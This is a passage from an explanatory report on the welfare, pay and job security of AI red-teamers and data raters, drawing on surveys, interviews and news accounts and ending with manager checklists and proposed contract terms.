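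Paying for new kinds of fault corrects this but makes red-teamers' income unpredictable. Once the developer has fixed the easy faults, a new kind might take eight hours to find on average. A red-teamer who works eight hours a day would then find nothing on about 37% of days. She also has a reason to hide half-finished ideas from colleagues and to report one fault as three. Someone has to decide which reports are new, preferably without knowing who sent them.

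Bonuses for severity seem sensible, since one leak of a customer's address matters more than fifty rude jokes, but they would depend partly on who judged the attack. In Anthropic's review, agreement on whether an attack had succeeded at all was only 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on finer grades of success was lower. Severity bonuses would also pay red-teamers to go after the most disturbing material, perhaps beyond what they had decided they could tolerate.

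Paying for time avoids most of this, because a red-teamer can then spend a day on an idea that comes to nothing or drop a topic that upsets her. The drawback is that a day without finds may have been idle. A manager can ask for a short record of what she tried and why, and can also plant a flaw in a test copy of the system to see whether the team finds it, though this tests only for faults somebody has already imagined.

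For most projects, hourly pay with a small bonus for finding new kinds of fault looks best. The team could split the bonus so that nobody loses money by sharing an idea. This advice is based on arithmetic and the effects of piece rates in other settings, since Anthropic didn't compare pay schemes. A project could test it by alternating schemes weekly, counting the distinct faults found under each, and asking red-teamers how they feel.

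### Evidence of strain

Some red-teamers say the work has harmed them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes two who wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that it "takes a deep emotional toll". The paper also reports interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which red-teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance (being constantly on guard). Some had moral injury, the guilt or shame of having acted against one's own values, and felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job.

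Red-teamers may feel guilty about what they say to a chatbot even though they know it is a machine. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. The signs were weaker but still present when the character communicated only by text. Pendse and colleagues conclude that playing a harmful part can cause distress that observing does not. That is a reasonable inference, although shocking a character who objects isn't the same as asking a chatbot for a racist speech.

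Organisations can add to the strain. Most companies in Ren's study offered no formal psychological support, and one red-teamer said staff had to look after their own mental health. Red teams tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced a defending team of 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

A woman at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that the job of testing AI-generated pornography had shifted to women. Men who disliked the work left or moved to other duties, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. If only some people on a project can refuse material, the worst of it will go to the rest.

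This evidence doesn't show how common serious distress is. The interviews are few, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk, but those who have left or fear breaking a confidentiality agreement are hard to reach. Inie's cheerful enthusiasts could choose what to look for and when to stop, so their experience doesn't contradict the accounts of distress. A manager can't remove all the unpleasantness from the work, but she can give her red-teamers much of the same freedom.

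### Telling people what they may see

People can choose freely only if they know what the work involves. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who design tasks for crowd workers involving sensitive content. Nine had designed tasks in which workers try to provoke harmful output. The designers had no shared standard for deciding what to disclose and mostly relied on their own judgement. One assumed that crowd workers were used to such content from being online, while another checked the material with colleagues to agree on how much was too much.

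They also gave different warnings. Some named the content or the feelings it might cause. Others wrote only that there might be sensitive or controversial material, or put "toxicity" in a list of keywords. One thought a warning was unnecessary if the task description was honest.

Some designers learned of the harm afterwards. One worker told a designer that a task had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. Another designer, who thought workers exaggerated their complaints, had stopped asking for feedback and so lost a way of hearing about harm.

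Many designers saw disclosure as a trade-off with data quality, and some feared that a clear warning would put people off or influence their answers. A warning might do so, but one designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly, perhaps because people who are upset or surprised stop trying. This is one person's impression, and a project could test it by comparing two versions of a warning, as long as both are specific enough for people to make an informed choice.

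Workers who leave a task early also have to be paid for the time they worked. One designer told workers that they could quit at any time without harm to their record, but those who quit lost their payment. If a one-hour task pays $12 and a worker becomes distressed after 40 minutes, she must either endure another 20 minutes or lose the whole $12. Paying her $8 for the time she has worked removes the penalty for leaving.

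A useful warning for the homework helper might read:

> You will write as a child who is unhappy and may be thinking about self-harm. About one reply in ten may be cruel or encourage self-harm. There are no images or sound. You can skip this topic, or stop at any point, without giving a reason. We will pay you for all the time you have worked and offer you another topic at the same rate.

The figure should come from a pilot. If the developer can't estimate it, the warning should say so.

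### Protections, and where they come from

Pendse and colleagues looked at other occupations with similar demands for ways to protect red-teamers. Actors who play violent or suffering characters sometimes find that the character's thoughts stay with them, so drama teachers recommend stepping out of the role afterwards and talking about how it felt. A red-teamer could use a separate account and a false name for her attacks. At the end of a session, she would log out, leave her desk and spend ten paid minutes talking with a colleague about the experience as well as the faults she found.

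Journalists who handle images of war try to measure and limit their exposure. Red-teamers could similarly have a weekly cap on hours for each subject, with other work in between. Content moderators make material easier to bear by shrinking images and turning off sound. Red-teamers can do this too, unless the fault they are testing for is in the sound.

The best evidence for peer support also comes from moderators. In research by Spence and colleagues, moderators who talked to coworkers were less distressed, as were those whose employers made mental health services available. Using the services was not significantly associated with lower distress, but the people who used them may have been more distressed to begin with. Some moderators avoided counselling because they worried that they would upset the counsellor or that their employer would find out.

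The table separates the measures Anthropic used in 2022 from those Pendse and colleagues propose to borrow. Even the measures Anthropic used were not really tested, because it had no comparison group.

| Protection | Who has used it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Specific warnings and a free choice of topic | Anthropic's red-teamers | Researchers report that people enjoyed the work; no comparison group |
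| Previews, hourly pay and a group chat | Anthropic's reviewers | Low average distress among those who answered; no comparison group |
| Stepping out of the role | Actors | Professional practice, untested on red-teamers |
| Limits on exposure | Conflict journalists, moderators | Moderators with more frequent exposure report more distress |
| Peer support | Moderators | An association with lower distress, which may not be causal |
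| Varied assignments | Social workers | A recommendation for preventing compassion fatigue |
| Secure employment with health cover | Full-time staff in moderation | Contractors often lack cover for treatment |

Insecure contracts weaken several of these protections. A contractor who needs next month's work may not admit she needs a rest, and counselling that ends with the contract won't help if her symptoms start later. Pendse and colleagues suggest that a professional body covering many companies could negotiate health cover and paid recovery time, much as the American actors' union does.

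Automation could spare red-teamers much routine exposure, but Pendse and colleagues expect it to leave them with the stranger and more disturbing cases that automated tools miss. Managers who automate part of the work therefore shouldn't assume that the rest will be as easy to bear as before.

### A manager's checklist

Before the work starts:

- Describe the subjects, the form of the material and how often it is likely to appear.
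- Let each person rule out subjects in private, without giving reasons, and check that refusals don't push the worst work onto one group.
- Pay for time, including breaks, debriefing and unfinished sessions.
- Write into the confidentiality agreement that red-teamers may discuss their feelings with colleagues, family and a therapist.
- Arrange counselling with an outside provider that doesn't report to the employer, and continue it after the contract ends.

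While it is going on:

- Track hours by subject for each person, since a team average can hide someone who does most of the work.
- Rotate people before they ask, and give them some time to follow their own ideas.
- Hold regular debriefings in which nobody has to describe what they saw.
- Tell the team which faults the developers have fixed.
- Ask everyone how they are after the first session, and ask those who leave as well.

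The well-being questions should be confidential and have no bearing on assignments or pay. Otherwise people will give whatever answer keeps them in work. People may also need help and not ask for it. Gillespie and colleagues make this point about the DEF CON event, whose organisers took it as a sign of safety that nobody had used the on-call therapists.

### Signs that someone should stop

Pendse and colleagues recommend a method from conflict journalism, in which each person writes down in advance how stress usually affects her. She can then notice a change from what is normal for her, which a manager might miss.

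| Where it shows | Possible signs |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Drinking more, taking risks, missing deadlines, avoiding colleagues |
| Emotions | Crying more easily than usual, irritability, shame about being good at the job |
| Beliefs | A feeling that the work is pointless; a role's opinions starting to seem like her own |
| Body | Poor sleep, nightmares, nausea, feeling spaced out |

One bad night is a reason for a red-teamer to switch topics or take a day off. She should stop this work, at least for now, if unwanted images or nightmares keep coming back, if she is drinking to get through it, if she can't get out of the role she plays, or if she asks to stop. Anyone who has thoughts of harming herself needs urgent professional help. These signs are not a diagnosis, and a clinician independent of the project should advise her on whether and when to return. She should keep her pay and have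 other work to move to, because if she loses her job for stopping, her colleagues will learn to hide the signs.

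## Keeping raters over months

Most raters have less security than a red-teamer who keeps her pay while she recovers. Whether they stay for months depends on conditions outside the task. Someone who likes labelling and does it well may still leave after three months because the work runs out, the platform suspends her account or another job pays more regularly.

Hours spent waiting for work add to the burden of a rater's job. If the company withholds pay she has earned, she has less reason to believe that good work brings a reward, so instrumentality falls. If nobody explains her scores, her expectancy falls too, because she can't tell what trying harder would change. And if the skill she gains doesn't lead to further opportunities, the work is worth no more to her than the fee.

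### Two surveys with opposite sponsors

Two 2025 surveys of American raters produced very different results. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which organises raters and belongs to the Communications Workers of America, released one of them, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, in September with the advocacy group TechEquity. The researchers tested their questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through workers' networks. The 160 respondents chose to take part, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to.

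Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data, paid for the other survey, which is reported in *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). The consultancy Oxford Economics wrote the report. In October 2025 it emailed a random selection of American raters on Outlier, Scale AI's own platform, and it analysed 914 replies. Random invitations are better than an open link, but Oxford Economics gives no response rate, and people who had given up on Outlier or lost their accounts were unlikely to answer.

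| | AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Scale AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 160 volunteers, at 28 companies | 914 raters on one platform |
| Pay | Median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week | Not reported |
| What attracts people | Interviewees valued remote work and flexible hours | 94% named income and 91% flexibility |
| Standards for staying in good standing | 14% found them completely clear | Not reported |
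| Prospects | 52% believed they were training AI to replace other workers | 75% hoped to use their skills in later AI or technology jobs |

The surveys contradict each other less than they seem to, because the researchers mostly asked about different things. A rater can take a job for the money and still find the pay too low to live on. Both groups also valued flexibility.

Oxford Economics emphasises that 94% of its respondents had another professional or academic activity, a figure that includes full-time carers and people whose only other work was freelance. Only 23% had a full-time job, and 87% spent their earnings from rating on living costs. In the union survey, 45% had no other job.

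Unpaid waiting lowers raters' effective hourly pay below the union's figures. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. A rater who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay averages $11.76 an hour.

### Pay in 2026

Expert work pays far more than general labelling. In an August 2026 article for The Conversation, a researcher describes interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia. Most did general tasks such as drawing boxes on images, and normally received as little as A$6 a day. Specialists with doctorates or similar qualifications could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour if they lived in a rich country, but specialist tasks were rare.

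American companies are recruiting many more specialists. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes the highest-paid workers. Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, pays about 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths.

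An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when the hours vary. An expert who gets three hours' work a week at $100 an hour earns $300, while a rater with the median pay and hours in the union survey earns $435. Qualifications don't guarantee expert work. One scientist told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her employer had recruited people with doctorates in biology and given them the same tasks as everyone else.

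### When the work or the pay stops

Raters can lose their jobs on a project without doing anything wrong. In November 2025, Business Insider followed up a Forbes story about Musen, a Mercor project for Meta. Contractors had heard that it would last until the end of the year, but Mercor ended it early. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, Musen had employed about 5,000 people at its peak and paid $21 an hour. Mercor offered them places on a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour, 24% less. One contractor who moved found the tasks nearly identical, according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Mercor's head of communications called the claims "inaccurate".

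Losing a project can matter most to people who enjoy it. Josh Dzieza interviewed a writer he calls Katya for *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). She wrote model answers for a chatbot through Mercor, liked the work and thought the pay was good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the rent on a flat. She signed the contract for her next project on a Sunday evening, had an introductory call 45 minutes later, and worked until she had to sleep. Insecurity can make raters accept more hours in the short run, but they will be too tired to read closely for some of those hours.

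A company can also leave raters with too little work by hiring too many people. A communications specialist called Victoria told the Turkish news site Bianet that her project's workforce had tripled soon after she joined. Her paid hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her final two weeks, and she spent much of her time refreshing the screen. If a project has 600 hours of work a week, 20 raters get 30 hours each and 60 raters get 10. Tasks get done sooner with 60 raters, but the raters lose income while they wait for work.

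Victoria's client also cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. One rater in the union survey described a similar arrangement at Telus, a company that supplies raters for Google products. He might have five minutes to check a long video, and believed that he would not be paid for any extra time. A rater on $14 an hour who is paid for only five minutes of a ten-minute task earns $7 an hour. A former Outlier worker described a harsher arrangement, in which people had two hours to make an AI misbehave and earned nothing if they failed.

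These accounts come from individuals, most of them anonymous because they feared reprisals or had signed confidentiality agreements. We can't tell from them how often companies withhold pay. But time pressure appears to be common. Among the 69% of union survey respondents who had to meet an average time per task, more than half said this time often wasn't enough to do the task accurately.

Low pay doesn't always drive people away if the work is steady. Deniz, whom Bianet also interviewed, worked for two years on a project at the Russian company Yandex. It paid its experts less than Mercor did but was known for stability and good team leaders. Deniz had come to trust those leaders, but then all 30 members of his team learned by email that the project was over.

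### Scores, suspensions and appeals

Half the respondents to the union survey found the standards for keeping their job somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. One respondent worked on several platforms that rejected tasks without giving a reason, and asked how anyone could improve without knowing why. Interviewees for The Conversation didn't know whether people or AI systems were judging their work, and had almost no right to appeal.

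Some raters who do appeal are unsuccessful. A reviewer with no expertise in business marked down a former Outlier worker who had it. Instead of dealing with the appeal, managers often advised raters to raise their average by doing more good work, which meant working extra hours to make up for someone else's mistake.

Wrong scores do the most harm when a company suspends people automatically. In the union survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those suspended went unpaid while it lasted. One worker lost three months' work on Outlier, and when she asked why, she received what looked like a standard email. She got her account back only after a manager she had written to intervened.

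Frequent checks make such mistakes likely over a long job, even if each check is accurate. Suppose a careful rater has a 2% chance of failing a weekly check through bad luck. Over 26 weeks, she has a 41% chance of failing at least once. If one failure leads to suspension, a project could suspend two in five of its careful raters within six months. Requiring two failures in a row cuts the chance to about 1%. Managers should therefore work out the risk over the whole time they hope to keep a rater, and have a person review the work before suspending anyone.

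### Where the skill leads

Raters often hope that the work will help their careers. In the Scale AI survey, 64% thought it offered good opportunities for progression, and half saw themselves working in AI or a related field in five to ten years. Oxford Economics surveyed only people who were still on the platform and didn't follow anyone into a later job.

Several people AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed had found few chances to advance. One, who had a doctorate, said colleagues were promised raises and then were the first to lose their jobs. Another said confidentiality agreements had kept her from describing her work on her CV. Under such agreements, a rater who spends a year learning to judge medical answers may be unable to tell the next employer about it.

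Many raters also believe that their work will put people out of jobs. In the union survey, 52% thought they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% thought they were training it to replace themselves. The sample was self-selected, and some respondents thought AI would never match their skills. But the belief has some basis. Everyone interviewed for The Conversation said that they were getting less work as AI improved and that the remaining tasks were harder. If a project pays $1 an item and the average time per item rises from four minutes to six, a rater's pay falls from $15 an hour to $10.

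Raters who expect to lose their jobs to an AI system may still have little reason to train it badly. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024, told the Wall Street Journal why he kept critiquing AI-written articles for Mercor. *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him as asking, "If I were to stop doing this, would that stop it?" He thought not. In Vroom's terms, replacement has a strongly negative valence for him, but his own effort hardly changes the chance of it, so the prospect gives him little reason to work badly.

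The belief is more likely to affect how much effort raters put into learning the job. Learning long guidelines takes unpaid attention and is worthwhile only if the job lasts. Someone who expects it to end next month may learn just enough to pass the checks. Neither survey measured accuracy, so this is a prediction. A manager can't honestly promise that AI will never do the work, but can tell raters how long the client has paid for and give them a reference that describes what they learned.

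### Whether turnover lowers the quality of data

According to The Conversation, companies prefer to keep experienced raters because new ones need training and take time to become efficient. This account comes from ten workers, not company records. Measured evidence is stronger for the claim that raters get faster with experience than for the common claim that high turnover makes the data less accurate.

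In the long labelling projects that Hata and colleagues followed, people who checked answers became about 25% faster, but their accuracy barely changed. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did become more accurate between rounds, from 75.1% to 82.7% without AI help, though weaker raters may have left. Both studies compared people at different stages of the work rather than projects with high and low turnover.

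The effect of turnover on accuracy should depend on how much raters learn and who leaves. Suppose a project has 100 raters, who are 80% accurate in their first month and 88% accurate after that. If 10 leave each month and the project replaces them, average accuracy is 87.2%. If 40 leave, it is 84.8%. The loss would be close to zero on a task that people master in an hour. Turnover would raise accuracy if mainly careless raters left.

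A direct test would divide raters into teams and guarantee a randomly chosen half of the teams 15 hours of work a week for three months. It would then compare the accuracy of all the work each team produced, including work by replacements, because comparing only the raters who stayed would leave out the effect of turnover.

Low turnover doesn't prove that conditions are good either. The Conversation reports that some companies recruit disabled people through local government schemes because these workers have few other options and are less likely to quit. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 European data workers, which found that many were highly educated but struggled to get other jobs, for example because they were migrants or cared for relatives. A rater who can't find another job may stay for years without being motivated to read closely.

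### The case for flexible contracts and the case for security

Companies have a good reason to avoid permanent contracts. A developer may need 500 people to compare legal answers this month and 50 to check Malay translations next month. If a labelling company put them all on salaries, it would pay many of them while they had no work. It would then charge clients more, and some projects would never happen.

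Many raters want flexibility too. In the Scale AI survey, 93% said setting their own hours had attracted them, and 30% worked fewer than ten hours a week. In the union survey, 34% had a disability, and some interviewees said they couldn't have done an ordinary job outside the home. A company that gave everyone fixed shifts would lose some of these people.

Workers reply that a company can let raters choose their hours and still pay them for time spent waiting and give them a month's notice instead of dismissing them by email. In 2024, technical writers and other staff who worked on Google's help pages for the contractor Accenture won a union contract that guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay. It also bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. They do different work from most raters, but they too work for a contractor on a technology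 company's product.

Guaranteeing raters a minimum number of hours can cost a company money, depending on how many raters it hires and how many hours it guarantees. Suppose a project needs 600 hours of work in busy weeks and 200 in quiet ones, and pays $20 an hour. With 20 raters, the company can guarantee each of them 10 hours a week without paying for idle time. Guaranteeing 20 hours would cost $4,000 for idle time in each quiet week. With 60 raters, a 10-hour guarantee would cost $8,000 for idle time in each quiet week. A modest guarantee therefore mainly discourages a company from hiring more people than it can keep busy.

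Raters also worry that better terms will lead companies to move the work. Kirn Gill, who rated search results for Telus in Missouri at $14 an hour, expected to lose his job when the state's minimum wage rose to $15. A client can reduce that risk by requiring the same terms wherever its supplier recruits, adjusted for local living costs.

### What replacing a rater costs

The figures in this example are invented. A project has 100 rater positions, each with 1,000 paid hours a year at $20 an hour. Over the year 120 people leave, which is more than the number of positions because some fall vacant more than once. The manager is considering a raise of $2 an hour, which would cost $200,000 a year. In one version of the project, raters draw boxes around pedestrians. In the other, they judge medical answers using long guidelines, and new raters are 20% slower than experienced ones for their first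 500 hours.

| | Drawing boxes | Judging medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and testing one replacement | $150 | $500 |
| Her pay during training | $100 | $800 |
| Trainers' time | $50 | $700 |
| Slower work while she learns | $200 | $2,000 |
| Cost of each departure | $500 | $4,000 |
| Yearly cost of 120 departures | $60,000 | $480,000 |
| Saving if the raise halves departures | $30,000 | $240,000 |
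| Result after paying for the raise | $170,000 worse off | $40,000 better off |

The raise can't pay for itself on the simple task, because even ending all turnover would save only $60,000. On the medical task, it pays for itself if it prevents at least 50 of the 120 departures. These calculations leave out any gain in accuracy, and raters may need a higher wage to live on even when the company wouldn't save money by paying it.

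The result also depends on who pays for learning. In the union survey, 26% of respondents received no pay for training, and 53% received none for qualifying tests. Suppose the medical project leaves training unpaid and pays by the item, so that slow beginners earn less. The company's cost per departure falls from $4,000 to $1,200, because raters bear the other $2,800, and halving departures saves the company only $72,000. Unpaid training can therefore make high turnover look cheap to a company even when the total cost is high.

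Before raising pay, a manager should find out why people leave. For a rater who works 10 hours a week at $20 an hour, a $2 raise adds $20 a week, while 10 more hours of work would add $200. Victoria complained mainly about her hours, so a higher rate would have done little to keep her.

### Terms for a contract

A company that buys rating work usually deals with a supplier, which may hire raters through subcontractors. The buyer can still set conditions for everyone who works on its project, but it has to accept some conditions too. If the buyer can cancel overnight, the supplier can't afford to give raters a month's notice.

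AWU-CWA and TechEquity point to standards that a buyer can start from, including Fairwork's five principles for online platforms and the Partnership on AI's guidelines for buying data work. They report that no major technology company has put such policies into practice. The figures below are starting points for negotiation.

| Subject | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
| Pay | The supplier pays raters at least an agreed hourly wage, counting training, tests and required waiting |
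| Time limits | The supplier bases limits on how long careful raters take, and pays for work that runs over for a good reason |
| Hours | The supplier guarantees 10 hours a week to each rater who wants them, and adds people only when existing raters have enough work |
| Cancellation | The buyer gives the supplier 30 days' notice or pays for those days, and the supplier does the same for raters |
| Renamed projects | Raters who move to substantially the same work keep their old rate |
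| Scores | Raters see the standards in writing, and an explanation of any score that affects their pay or access to work |
| Appeals | A qualified person who didn't give the score decides within five working days, and restores any pay lost through a mistake |
| Suspension | A person reviews the evidence first, and the supplier pays out all money already earned |
| References | Raters may describe the type of work and the skills involved without naming the client |
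| Subcontractors | Every company in the chain follows the same terms |

The contract should also let the buyer inspect pay records and survey raters without the supplier seeing individual answers. Each month, the supplier would report raters' total pay divided by all their hours, including waiting time. It would also report how many raters left, how many it suspended and how many appeals succeeded. If raters win half their appeals, the buyer should have experts recheck the scoring before using the scores to decide who stays.
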